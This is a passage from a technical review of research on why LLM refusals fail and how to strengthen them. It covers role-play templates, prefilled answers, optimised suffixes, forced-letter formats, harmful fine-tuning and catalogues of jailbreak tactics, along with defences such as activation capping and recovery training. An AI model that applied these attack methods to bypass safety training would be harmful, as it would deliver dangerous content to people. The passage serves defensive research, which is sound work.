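Suppose r is (3, 0) at both the request and the start of the answer. If role-play changes the contrast to (2.4, 1) at the request, ρ there is 7.2 / 9, or 0.8. If it changes the contrast to (0.3, 0.9) at the start of the answer, ρ there is 0.9 / 9, or 0.1.

The measured values were close to these. In the late layers of three models, when role-play turned a refusal into an answer, ρ was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the start of the response. When the model still refused, ρ at the start of the response was 0.26 to 0.30. Chowdhury and colleagues call the link between these two positions the safety relay, and the loss of signal along it safety-relay attenuation.

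Part of this pattern arises because each token can draw only on the text before it. Instructions that follow the request therefore cannot alter the activations at the request, but they can alter those at the start of the answer. Most of the contrast also disappeared when the model still refused, so its loss alone does not determine whether the model complies. Some templates left few of these refusals to average, and with Llama two of the four left only four or five.

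The contrast could also shrink because harmless requests started to look harmful. In one test on Llama with a partial role-play template, the model gave harmful content in response to 31% of the supposedly harmless requests. The plain prompts also included a short system message that the role-play prompts lacked, which complicates the comparison. Gemma does not accept system messages, so its two conditions matched in this respect. It showed the same pattern, with 0.80 at the request and 0.11 at the start of the answer.

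### Restoring the signal

Interventions give stronger evidence that the start of the answer matters. Chowdhury and colleagues added the missing contrast, r − δ, to the activations at that point. At the best settings, this restored refusal in every case where role-play had removed it. When they removed the contrast from plain harmful requests, up to 96.8% of them no longer led to a refusal. They computed and tested these changes on the same requests, so the figures are probably somewhat too high.

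They also divided each template into a persona, a scenario and closing instructions, and tested every combination. On average, adding the scenario to the closing instructions raised the share of harmful answers by 38.4 percentage points, and adding the closing instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7. Adding the persona to both raised it by only 12.4.

They then searched Llama for the components that carry these effects. They replaced the output of three attention heads in layer 15 with what those heads had produced without the scenario, which cut harmful answers by 56.2 percentage points on 258 requests (95% confidence interval 49.6 to 62.6). Replacing the output of the feed-forward block in layer 10 partly reversed the effect of the closing instructions and cut harmful answers by 33.3 points. Replacing the output of random groups of heads did not have these effects.

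These components influence the answer, but Chowdhury and colleagues did not find a chain connecting them. They tested whether the feed-forward block in layer 10 acts through three influential heads in layer 12. Holding the heads at their original outputs left the block's effect unchanged, so that effect does not seem to depend on them. "Relay" therefore describes where the signal weakens, and nobody has yet identified a mechanism that carries it.

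A defence that only restored the signal would also cause over-refusal. When Chowdhury and colleagues reversed the scenario's average effect on the activations, refusal of harmless requests rose by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. HARC trains against over-refusal by penalising both signals on harmless requests, though its team did not test it on these templates.

### Movement away from the Assistant

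A different explanation is that role-play moves the model away from the character its developers trained it to play. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this character in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer 240 questions in 275 roles, using five prompts per role, and kept the answers that expressed the role well enough. For each role, they averaged the activations over all tokens of these answers.

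The roles varied most along one dimension. Evaluators, consultants and analysts lay at one end, close to the models' ordinary behaviour, and ghosts, bards and tricksters lay at the other. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the average activation in ordinary answers minus the average over fully adopted roles. In two model families, they also applied a chat model's axis to a version without chat training. Moving that version towards the Assistant end made it describe itself more as a helpful human, such as a therapist or consultant, so developers seem to build the Assistant partly from characters already in the pretraining text.

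A set of 1,100 jailbreak prompts, each assigning the model a persona likely to comply with a harmful question, drew harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. Pushing activations towards the Assistant end significantly reduced harmful answers. The models usually still engaged with the question but gave harmless advice, and outright refusals rose only slightly. Pushing activations the other way made the jailbreaks slightly more successful.

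Position on the axis also helped predict later harm. Lu and colleagues had a model answer an unrelated question in some role, then asked it a harmful one. The further the first answer lay from the Assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52 across the models. Squaring these shows that position accounts for only 15% to 27% of the variation. The nature of the character also matters, since an angel and a demon lay about equally far from the Assistant but the demon gave more harmful answers. Answers near the Assistant end were very rarely harmful, so staying there offers protection, but moving away from it does not always lead to harm.

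Models can also move away from the Assistant end without a jailbreak. In simulated conversations, they stayed close to it when helping with code but drifted away when users discussed emotional problems or asked about the model's nature. The user's latest message predicted the model's position well, but not how much that position had changed since the previous answer.

### Capping activations

Lu and colleagues limit this drift with activation capping. It sets a minimum value τ for the component along the axis v, which has length one here, and leaves the activation alone if it is already above that value:

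h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Suppose v is (1, 0) and τ is 2. An activation of (0.5, 3) is 1.5 below the minimum along v, so capping moves it to (2, 3). An activation of (2.6, 3) stays the same. Because capping changes only activations below the minimum, it should disturb ordinary answers less than adding a vector every time.

Lu and colleagues set the cap's threshold, τ, at the 25th percentile of values from their original role-play experiments, roughly the average for ordinary Assistant answers. They applied the cap at every token, in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, and the models showed no overall loss on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

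A 60% cut from the original success rates of 65.3% to 88.5% would still leave roughly 26% to 35% of the jailbreaks working. Lu and colleagues also appear to have chosen the best settings using the same tests they report, which may make the result look better than it would on new prompts. Capping could worsen legitimate role-play, such as writing dialogue for a villain, which none of the four capability tests covers. Anyone running an open-weight model can also leave capping out, as they can other corrections applied at run time.

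### Comparing the two explanations

The relay account predicts that the harm signal is still present at the request, and that restoring it at the start of the answer brings back refusal. The evidence supports both predictions, subject to the reservations about how the signal was measured. HARC's result for persona attacks on Llama and Zhao and colleagues' finding that some jailbreak templates suppressed the refusal signal while leaving the harmfulness score high are both consistent with the account. But it does little to explain why a scenario or a set of instructions would weaken the link.

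The Assistant Axis suggests that a model can recognise harm without refusing because it is predicting what a less scrupulous character would say. This also explains why models can become more harmful after an unrelated role-play or a long emotional conversation, which the relay account does not address. The steering experiments support a causal role for the axis, but its correlation with harm is moderate, so distance from the Assistant is only part of the explanation.

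The axis does not easily explain how Chowdhury and colleagues' templates work. If role-play worked mainly by changing the model's character, the persona should have been the most important part of the templates, but it added the least. Two of the four templates also cast the model as an analyst, a role that Lu and colleagues found near the Assistant end of the axis. The scenario and closing instructions may still have moved the model along the axis, but nobody has measured this.

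Restoring the contrast at the start of the answer makes models refuse, while moving them towards the Assistant mostly makes them give harmless advice. The two interventions therefore probably act on different parts of the process, even if moving away from the Assistant end of the axis is one way to weaken the relay. Most of the relay evidence also comes from smaller models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, while the axis evidence comes from models with 27 to 70 billion.

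Researchers could test the connection by applying both methods to the same jailbreaks. If capping the axis also restored the contrast between harmful and harmless requests at the start of the answer, movement away from the Assistant would be a likely cause of the weakened contrast. If capping stopped the harmful answers without restoring the contrast, the two accounts would describe separate weaknesses, and a developer would need to fix both.

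## Why refusal depends on the first words of the answer

Chowdhury and colleagues made models refuse again by restoring the harm signal just before the answer began, but the first words of the answer also matter. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training mainly changes how a model is likely to start its reply, which they call shallow safety alignment. If the model gets past the first few tokens without refusing, it continues much as it would have without safety training.

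### A change concentrated in the opening tokens

On 330 harmful requests, Llama 2 7B Chat, a model from 2023, began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi and colleagues also tested its base version, which had no safety training. The base version gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when they made its reply begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The same opening lowered the rate for the base version of Gemma 7B from 85.4% to 1.0%. In ordinary text, someone who starts by declining rarely goes on to help, and base models have already learned this pattern. Safety training can therefore get a model to refuse plain harmful requests by making a few opening words more likely and changing little else.

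To see whether this happens in practice, they compared each base model with its chat version one token at a time:

1. Take a harmful request and a full harmful answer to it. A jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote these answers.
2. Give both models the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the answer.
3. Measure how far their probabilities for token k differ.
4. Repeat this at every position and average over the requests.

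The measure in step 3 is KL divergence, summed over every token v in the vocabulary:

D = Σ P_chat(v) × log(P_chat(v) / P_base(v))

For both Llama and Gemma, the two models being compared differed much more on the first few tokens than on later ones.

The table below illustrates the pattern with invented numbers for a hypothetical model that either continues the harmful answer or starts to refuse at each of four points.

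| Harmful answer so far (invented example) | Base model: chance of refusing next | Safety-trained model: chance of refusing next | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5% | 99% | 2.91 |
| One word of agreement | 2% | 40% | 0.90 |
| Half a sentence | 1% | 10% | 0.14 |
| A full sentence | 1% | 2% | 0.004 |

The probability that the safety-trained model passes all four points without refusing is 0.01 × 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.98, or about 0.5%. If an attacker writes the first half-sentence of the answer, only the last two points remain, and the probability rises to 0.90 × 0.98, or about 88%. A test that used only plain requests would not reveal this weakness.

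The real figures were less extreme but followed the same pattern. Llama 2 7B Chat gave harmful answers 42.1% of the time when Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% when they supplied forty.

Researchers suggest that ordinary training methods make refusal depend on the first words of the answer. People who write examples for supervised training do not normally write answers that start to help with a harmful request and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, once nearly all of the model's answers open with a refusal, training has few chances to correct what the model would write after a harmful opening.

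The same weakness could explain several other attacks. Optimised-suffix attacks usually search for a string that makes an agreeable opening likely, which is easier than making a whole harmful answer likely. Someone who samples many replies at different randomness settings will occasionally get one that does not open with the usual apology. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples changed the first tokens most, and just six updates raised the share of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

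The KL measurement alone is not conclusive, because part of the decline may be a general effect of chat training. Qi and colleagues cite earlier work in which the gap between base and chat models also shrank over the course of answers unrelated to safety. A better test is to train the model to refuse later in the answer and see which attacks stop working.

### Teaching a model to recover

Qi and colleagues did this with recovery examples, in which an answer begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. They built and used the data as follows:

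1. Collect 256 harmful requests that do not appear in the tests.
2. Have the original Llama 2 7B Chat write a refusal to each one, and a jailbroken copy write a harmful answer.
3. Each time a request comes up in training, choose a number k. Half the time k is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal. Otherwise k is a random number from 1 to 100.
4. Show the model the request and the first k tokens of the harmful answer, and train it to write the refusal next.
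5. Mix in harmless requests, paired with the original model's own answers, to keep the rest of its behaviour the same.

The switch often comes in the middle of a sentence, so the text is incoherent and people would be unlikely to write it themselves. The objective is to minimise

L = 0.2 × E[−log P(refusal | harmful request, first k tokens of harmful answer)] + 0.8 × E[−log P(original answer | harmless request)]

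The first term covers only the refusal. The harmful opening is part of the input, so the model does not learn to produce it.

A GPT-4 judge scored the answers, and only those with the highest harm rating counted as successes. These are the attack success rates, averaged over three runs:

| Attack | Test set | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens supplied | HEx-PHI | 42.1% | 2.8% |
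| First 20 tokens supplied | HEx-PHI | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | HEx-PHI | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix (GCG) | HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised suffix (GCG) | AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings | HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings | MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The results for suffixes and sampling are the most informative because the training data contained neither attack. They support the idea that both attacks exploit the same weakness as prefilled answers. But suffixes still worked almost a fifth of the time, so they probably do more than change the first words of the answer. A suffix stays in the model's input throughout the answer and may keep weakening refusal at later tokens.

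The table compares the trained model with the original, so some of the improvement could come from the additional ordinary refusals. Results for DeepRefusal suggest that ordinary refusals alone are not enough against prefilled answers, which usually worked against the version trained without harmful openings.

General usefulness fell slightly. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of an older reference model, the win rate dropped from 51.8% to 49.5%. But AlpacaEval consists of ordinary requests, so it is a poor test of over-refusal.

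Qi and colleagues could only add recovery examples to a finished chat model, because Meta had not published its full safety training process. They found that fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo the new model's safety training, and they warn that adaptive attacks may defeat it. Their training covered harmful openings of up to 100 tokens, and the tests reported here went up to 40. The results therefore do not show what happens when a model is several paragraphs into a harmful answer.

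For companies that let customers fine-tune their models, they propose a separate loss that protects the first five tokens. It multiplies each token's usual gradient by

w = 2σ(β × log(P_original / P_new))

where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strict the protection is. Suppose fine-tuning has raised a token's probability from 1% to 10%. With the β of 2 used for tokens two to five, the gradient shrinks to about 2% of its usual size. With the β of 0.1 used after the fifth token, 89% remains. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, attacks succeeded on 4.6% of requests with this loss, compared with 88.9% without it. On a mathematics dataset, the protected model learned somewhat less, reaching 37.4% accuracy instead of 41.7%. Someone who has the weights can simply use an ordinary loss.

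### What a prefilled answer does inside the model

In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) studied prefilled answers by making every reply from four small models (1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters) begin with a short phrase of agreement. Three of the models had refused 98% to 100% of harmful requests without the phrase, and refused at most 5% with it. The fourth model's refusal rate fell from 63% to zero. With the phrase, a model's refusals distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones no better than chance. Kwon also used a probe to score each request for harm from 0 to 1, based on the activation at the last token of the prompt. The harmful requests that the models answered still had average harm scores of 0.91 to 0.98.

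Kwon acknowledges that these scores could not have fallen, because words placed in the answer cannot change the activations in the prompt. They do show that the models had registered the harm strongly and answered anyway. The harm signal still had some influence when the prefill was weaker. In a test where the model refused 41 of 70 requests, it was somewhat more likely to refuse those with higher harm scores.

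To find where refusal fails, Kwon added the harm direction to the activations of Qwen 2.5 1.5B at different points in the answer. The window consisted of the prefilled words and the next 18 tokens:

| Where Kwon added the harm direction | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|
| Whole window | 41% |
| First half | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| First position only | 9% |

The "first half" here is the prefill and about seven tokens after it, which is much less than half of a typical answer. Adding the direction only to tokens after the prefill restored at most 3% of refusals, so the effect depends on adding it to the prefilled words. Some of the effect comes from disturbing the model in any way. In a closely related test, random directions of the same size as the harm direction restored 14% of refusals on average, compared with 48% for the harm direction.

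Kwon got a stronger result with a vector taken from the model's own state during a refusal. The vector is the difference between the model's average early activations when it refused normally and when it had a prefilled answer. Adding it over the first half of the window restored refusal for 74% of new harmful requests, while a random vector restored none. Refusals of harmless requests rose only from 12% to 18%. The early state that leads to refusal therefore contains more than the harm direction.

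A prefill might suppress a safety mechanism, or the model might just be continuing the text it was given. To distinguish these explanations, Kwon blocked attention from early answer tokens to the prefilled words. In the chat model, this raised refusals from 3% to 24%, while refusals were 1% when Kwon blocked the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt. In the base model, blocking attention to the prefill cut harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. A 7-billion-parameter base model gave similar results.

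The base model has no trained refusal to suppress, so its dependence on the prefill must come from ordinary text continuation. The chat model probably depends on the prefill for largely the same reason. Safety training did add some tendency to refuse, because blocking attention to the prefill moved more probability towards refusal words in the chat model than in the base model. Kwon's experiments do not show whether the prefill suppresses this tendency or outweighs it. Most harmful requests still got no refusal when attention was blocked, so attention to the prefill is only part of the explanation.

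This is a problem for defences that only protect a direction in the prompt, because a prefill leaves that direction intact. Fail-closed alignment, for example, did little to protect Llama 3 8B from prefilled answers. Kwon also found that strengthening the harm direction in the prompt did not restore refusal. To stop prefill attacks, training has to affect what the model does after a harmful answer has begun. Recovery examples and circuit breakers do this, and HARC's response-side loss is meant to.

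A monitor could instead check the prompt and block the request before the model answers. A prefill cannot change the prompt that the monitor checks, though a jailbreak that rewrites the prompt can. Kwon's probe was also too narrow to serve as a general monitor. Its average score was 0.97 on harmful requests worded like its training data and only 0.49 on those worded differently.

Most of the causal tests used the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, although Kwon repeated several on Phi-3-mini. The same prefill was less effective on two larger models, reducing refusals to 24% in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and to 15% in a 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 model.

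### Why identical openings make refusal easier to remove

The opening words may also explain why one direction controls so much of refusal. Labunets studied this in OLMo 2 1B, an open model whose developers also released versions from several stages of training. When a model learns to begin a refusal with token r, the gradient at its last-layer activation is

g = (average of all token vectors, weighted by their current probabilities) − (vector for r)

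Training moves the activation towards the vector for r. If every refusal starts with "I", every example pushes the activations in roughly the same direction, whatever the request was about.

Labunets measured this concentration by stable rank. Take a table with one row for each example's change in activation, and let σ₁, σ₂ and so on be its singular values, from largest to smallest. Then

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

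The stable rank divides the total strength of the changes by their strength along the strongest direction. If two changes are both (3, 0), the stable rank is 18 / 18, or 1. If the second change is (0, 3) instead, it is 18 / 9, or 2. For the opening tokens themselves, the formula reduces to one divided by the share of refusals with the most common opening. Sixteen equally common openings give a stable rank of 16. If half the refusals start the same way, the stable rank is at most 2.

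In OLMo 2 1B, the differences between 60 harmful requests and the average harmless one had a stable rank of about 1 to 3. Refusal was therefore concentrated in very few directions, even though the requests varied.

In a controlled test, Labunets trained the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings. Each version trained until it refused about 60% of the questions. With more openings, the stable rank rose, and removing the difference-of-means direction eliminated fewer refusals. When Labunets tracked two of the versions throughout training, the largest drop in the refusal rate was 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 with 16. On 40 questions, those drops would be 22 and 15 lost refusals, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

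Varying the openings in the training data is easy, but the evidence for it comes from one small model and English text. The attack removed only one direction, and an attacker who removed several might do better. Adding variety to the data may also have a limited effect on the model's behaviour. In one existing safety dataset, the answers began in many more ways than the OLMo model's own refusals to the same prompts. There is also no obvious reason why varied openings would stop a prefilled answer, since the attacker replaces the opening the model would have chosen.

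### Building safety checks into pretraining

Recovery examples make up a tiny part of what a model sees in training. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, propose giving the model much more practice by adding safety judgements to its pretraining text. Their method, Safety Reflection Pretraining, has four steps:

1. Split each document into passages of up to about 100 words.
2. Have a small safety classifier label each passage as safe, or as unsafe with a category such as violence.
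3. Insert the label after the passage. After an unsafe label, end the text, so that the model learns to stop there.
4. Add the same labels to the answers used in later fine-tuning, and put a judgement of the request at the start of each answer.

The model then keeps checking its own text as it writes, so even after a prefilled opening it can still label the passage unsafe and stop.

Li and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. Prefilled answers and optimised suffixes succeeded less often against it than against an otherwise similar model without reflections. The model with reflections also did better than SafeLM, whose developers had filtered and rewritten unsafe pretraining data. The fine-tuning data included recovery examples, apparently for the model without reflections too, so such examples may offer less protection in a model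 this small.

To check whether pretraining mattered, they trained another version that saw the labels only during fine-tuning. It identified 80.35% of unsafe answers, compared with 91.22% for the full method. But about 5% of the answers the full method labeled unsafe were safe, compared with about 2% for the fine-tuning-only version.

Another experiment tested whether removing harmful text from the pretraining data would be enough. It used an invented world of drugs and their effects, in which the only forbidden knowledge was which drug would cause a given injury. The first filtered dataset left out every statement of this knowledge but kept statements about side effects, such as that a certain drug leads to heart failure. The model could still work backwards from these, and prefilling its answers obtained forbidden information 30.6% of the time. When the forbidden statements were rewritten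 as warnings, the rate was 43.0%. Removing every mention of an unsafe outcome brought the rate close to zero but cut accuracy on permitted questions to 53.89%. With reflections added to the first filtered dataset, the attack succeeded 7.6% of the time and accuracy was 75.0%. The world is artificial and the model had only 135 million parameters, but the test shows that a model can derive harmful answers from data that contains none.

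The protection fails when someone other than the provider controls the fine-tuning. When the provider mixed about 30 of its own examples into the customer's data and made every reply start with a reflection, attacks succeeded 7.0% of the time after harmful fine-tuning. Without those two measures they succeeded 79.5% of the time, and even fine-tuning on school mathematics raised the success rate from zero to 20.75%. Li and colleagues therefore leave protecting open-weight models as an unsolved problem.

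### Answer formats that leave no room to refuse

Some instructions rule out the usual refusal without supplying any of the answer. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each model was given the questions with and without the answer options. Both refused some questions when the options were left out, but almost none when they were included. The models chose the correct option about as often on the questions they refused without options as on the rest.

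The main cause was the instruction to reply with only a letter, rather than the options themselves. On questions that Llama usually refused in open form, the token that typically begins its refusals still had a probability of about 0.5 when the prompt added only the options. Adding the instruction lowered this to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. Merely telling the model that the question was multiple-choice had much less effect. This resembles the conflict of objectives that Wei and colleagues described.

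Unlike a prefill, the instruction is part of the prompt, so it can weaken the refusal signal before the answer begins. In Llama, the cosine similarity between the activations and the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12 for open questions that the model usually refused. It fell to about 0.035 for the same questions in multiple-choice form, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. A defence that keeps this signal strong might help, even though it would miss a prefilled answer. Recovery training helps little because the answer is complete after one token.

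Epifantsev and colleagues also switched off the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters. In Llama, the probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of the refusal token rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off random heads in the same layers changed little. This suggests that choosing a letter competes with refusing. However, refusal remained very unlikely in Llama and did not return in Qwen. A single letter gives an attacker little information, so the finding matters mainly for safety testing. A model's score on these questions measures what it knows about dangerous subjects and provides almost no evidence of whether it would refuse to explain them.

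## Training on tactics that recur across attacks

The defences described so far start from weaknesses inside the model, but defences can also start from what attacks have in common. Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) propose in *Adversarial Déjà Vu* that new jailbreaks mostly recombine tactics from earlier ones. If so, a model that learns to resist many combinations of these tactics should also resist future attacks.

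Attackers combine techniques. In *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), annotators gave most of the jailbreak conversations they studied more than one technique label, and *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) builds its test attacks by joining "primitives" into "composites". The hypothesis of Dabas and colleagues also implies that the number of basic tactics is limited and that published attacks already contain most of them.

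### Building a dictionary of tactics

*Adversarial Déjà Vu* draws on 32 attack papers published between November 2022 and November 2024. Its pipeline works roughly as follows:

1. Take a plain harmful request and the jailbroken version that an attack made from it.
2. Have a language model name and describe each tactic that turned one into the other.
3. Convert each description into a vector with an embedding model, which places texts with similar meanings close together.
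4. Use sparse dictionary learning to find a smaller set of vectors, called primitives, that can rebuild all the others a few at a time.
5. Have a language model write a name and definition for each primitive.

The tactics include presenting a request as academic work, invoking an authority and asking for program code. The papers yielded 16,901 tactics, which the pipeline compressed about 43-fold, into about 397 primitives. The project page gives the compression as about 35-fold, which would fit if only about 13,900 tactics went into the dictionary and the rest were kept for testing, but this is a guess.

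A forerunner, *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), collected tactics from real chatbot conversations rather than from papers. GPT-4 found 105,438 tactics in 16,854 prompts, and grouping similar descriptions reduced these to 5,688 clusters. Clustering puts each tactic in one group, whereas dictionary learning can treat it as a mixture of dictionary entries, which is one reason a dictionary can be much smaller.

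### Rebuilding a new tactic from old ones

In its standard form, sparse dictionary learning minimises

Σᵢ ( ‖xᵢ − Daᵢ‖² + λ‖aᵢ‖₁ )

Here xᵢ is the vector for one description, the columns of D are the primitives, and aᵢ contains the weight of each primitive in the mixture. The first term measures how far the mixture is from xᵢ. The second adds up the sizes of the weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero, and λ sets the strength of that push. Building the dictionary means adjusting both D and the weights. D then stays fixed, and reconstructing a new tactic only requires finding its weights.

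Suppose the primitive for setting a request in fiction has the vector (1, 0, 0), the primitive for claiming official authority has the vector (0, 1, 0), and a new tactic has the vector (0.7, 0.3, 0.1). Without the penalty, the best reconstruction is 0.7 of the first primitive plus 0.3 of the second, or (0.7, 0.3, 0). It misses only the final 0.1, which accounts for less than 2% of the vector's squared length. With a penalty of λ = 0.1, the weights shrink to 0.65 and 0.25, and any primitive whose weight would have been below 0.05 drops out.

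A tactic at (0.1, 0.1, 0.9) would count as new. No mixture of the two primitives can reproduce the 0.9, which makes up about 98% of the tactic's squared length.

The weights apply only to the descriptions. A weight of 0.7 does not mean that fiction accounts for 70% of an attack's success.

### What the split by date can show

Dabas and colleagues built the dictionary from attacks published before 15 August 2024 and used it to reconstruct tactics from later attacks. They needed only about five to seven primitives, on average, to reconstruct each tactic. As the dictionary covered more attacks, its explainability score rose and then levelled off at about 4.3 to 4.4 (the project page does not state the scale). They interpret this plateau as a sign that new attacks are becoming less novel.

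Splitting the attacks by date means the dictionary was built from earlier papers and could not have reproduced later tactics simply by storing them. The result is reasonable evidence that attacks published in late 2024 reused a lot of earlier material. However, the later attacks cover only about three months, and academic researchers tend to build on recent papers, so the result provides little evidence about slower changes, such as new attacks on models that reason before answering or use tools. Attacks from 2025 and 2026 would be a much harder test.

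The score may also have plateaued because the descriptions or the scoring method had reached their limit. In that case, whatever the dictionary still fails to explain could be what is new about the later attacks.

Five to seven primitives also allow more freedom than they seem to. There are about five trillion ways to choose six primitives from 397, even before setting the weights, so common primitives can combine to describe an attack that is new. The reconstructions would be more convincing if the same dictionary did badly at reconstructing descriptions of other things, such as sales techniques or ordinary writing instructions.

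A language model asked to describe an unusual tactic may also call it a form of fiction or authority and leave out what makes it unusual. The description would then be easy to reconstruct even though the attack was new. Splitting the papers by date does not prevent this, because the pipeline describes early and late tactics in the same way. Researchers could check for this by having people describe a sample of the later tactics without seeing the dictionary, then testing whether the reconstructions are still as good.

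### Training on combinations

Adversarial Skill Compositional Training (ASCoT) uses the dictionary to generate training data. It selects primitives, rewrites a harmful request to combine them, and trains the model to resist the rewritten request. One published example combines a request for program code with an appeal to authority.

The 397 primitives allow 78,606 pairs and more than ten million sets of three, so training can include only a small sample. ASCoT therefore relies on the model generalising to combinations it has not seen. Dabas and colleagues also report that training on simple prompts was not enough to defend against complex attacks, and that the model needed training on prompts that combined more tactics.

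It also matters what a model learns to do with harmless requests that use the same tactics. People have good reasons to write fiction or mention their profession, and a model that treats such framing as a warning sign will refuse them. *WildTeaming at Scale* addressed this with four kinds of training data. It paired plain harmful requests, and versions rewritten with two to seven tactics, with refusals. It paired plain harmless requests, and similarly rewritten versions, with helpful answers. The study trained Llama 2 7B on different parts of this data together with ordinary instructions:

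| Safety data added | Success of rewritten harmful requests | Success of jailbreaks from the DAN collection | Rewritten harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| Plain requests only, harmful and harmless | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Harmful requests only, plain and rewritten | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |
| All four kinds | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |

Without harmless examples in its training data, the model refused more than half of the harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks. Adding them nearly eliminated these refusals and also made the model more resistant to the DAN collection. The first column overstates the method's strength because the same pipeline generated the training and test prompts. The DAN jailbreaks, which people wrote separately, still succeeded 14% of the time.

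Dabas and colleagues report that ASCoT substantially improved the resistance of Llama 3.1 8B and Zephyr 7B to unseen attacks while keeping over-refusal low. These attacks included multi-turn jailbreaks, which the developers of circuit breakers had not claimed to stop. Dabas and colleagues also compared an ASCoT model with two commercial reasoning models from 2025. The ASCoT model did better than OpenAI's o4-mini on most families of attack, with similar over-refusal, and they describe it as competitive with Claude Sonnet 4.

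The comparison with commercial models is hard to interpret. A small model may give less harmful answers because it knows less or cannot follow a complicated prompt, as when GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted Base64 attacks better than GPT-4. Comparing each small model before and after training is fairer because its knowledge stays largely the same.

### Variety or quantity

A developer can also repair one gap at a time. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found that refusal training often missed harmful requests put in the past tense, a case of mismatched generalisation. Adding such examples to GPT-3.5 Turbo's fine-tuning data cut the attack's success rate from 74% to zero, but raised over-refusal from 3% to 22%. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* reports that the newer Claude Opus 4 and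 Claude Sonnet 4 were also particularly vulnerable to past-tense requests when OpenAI (2025) tested them.

Dabas and colleagues conclude that covering more tactics is key to defending against new attacks, and that adding data is not enough. Larger datasets usually contain more tactics, so separating the two effects requires keeping the number of examples fixed and changing only how many tactics they cover.

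Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *TRIDENT*, made such a comparison with Llama 3.1 8B. They trained three versions on refusals to the same underlying harmful requests. One version saw every request in the past tense, another saw them all rewritten by a method that paraphrases and restructures text, and the third saw a mixture of six methods, including both of these. An attack counted as successful only if GPT-4o mini gave the answer the highest harm rating:

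| Training | Past-tense requests | Requests with a persona | DAN collection | JailbreakV collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 41% | 44% | 49% | 45% |
| Past tense only | 12% | 49% | 30% | 28% |
| Paraphrasing and restructuring only | 20% | 36% | 26% | 24% |
| Mixture of six methods | 3% | 9% | 20% | 19% |

Training only on the past tense helped against past-tense requests but not against personas. Training on the mixture worked better against both, even though it included fewer past-tense examples. This is good evidence that variety helps when the amount of data stays the same.

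This result is weaker evidence about unseen tactics, because the mixture included personas. On the DAN and JailbreakV collections, which the six methods did not produce, the mixture's lead over the paraphrasing version was only five or six percentage points. The mixture kept only rewrites that had worked on Llama 3.1 8B, so some of its advantage may come from harder examples unless Wu and colleagues filtered the other two datasets in the same way. These tests contained only harmful requests, so they do not measure over-refusal. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that future jailbreaks may use tactics that are not in their data.

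In *WildTeaming at Scale*, training on as few as 2,000 safety examples greatly improved behaviour, but it took up to 60,000, mixed with 150,000 ordinary examples, for the model to respond satisfactorily to more than 95% of the test requests.

Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, measured the variety of jailbreak prompts by the model's activations instead of by descriptions. They took 1,494 prompts from 32 papers and recorded each prompt's last-token activation in a middle layer of Mistral 7B. They then built a training set by repeatedly adding the prompt whose activation was farthest from its nearest neighbour among those already chosen. After training on 100 prompts chosen this way, the model refused 498 of 2,000 test jailbreaks, compared with 461 when the training prompts were chosen at random.

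This method beat random selection at all six dataset sizes on both test sets. But the margins were at most 37 refusals in 2,000, and the dataset sizes are not independent tests, because each larger selection contains the smaller ones. Doubling the number of random prompts from 50 to 100 had a much larger effect, raising refusals from 125 to 461. Some of that increase may come from variety, since a larger random sample also covers more tactics. Kang and colleagues present their result as an advantage over choosing prompts by textual variety, but a comparison with random selection does not test that.

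### Similar descriptions and shared causes

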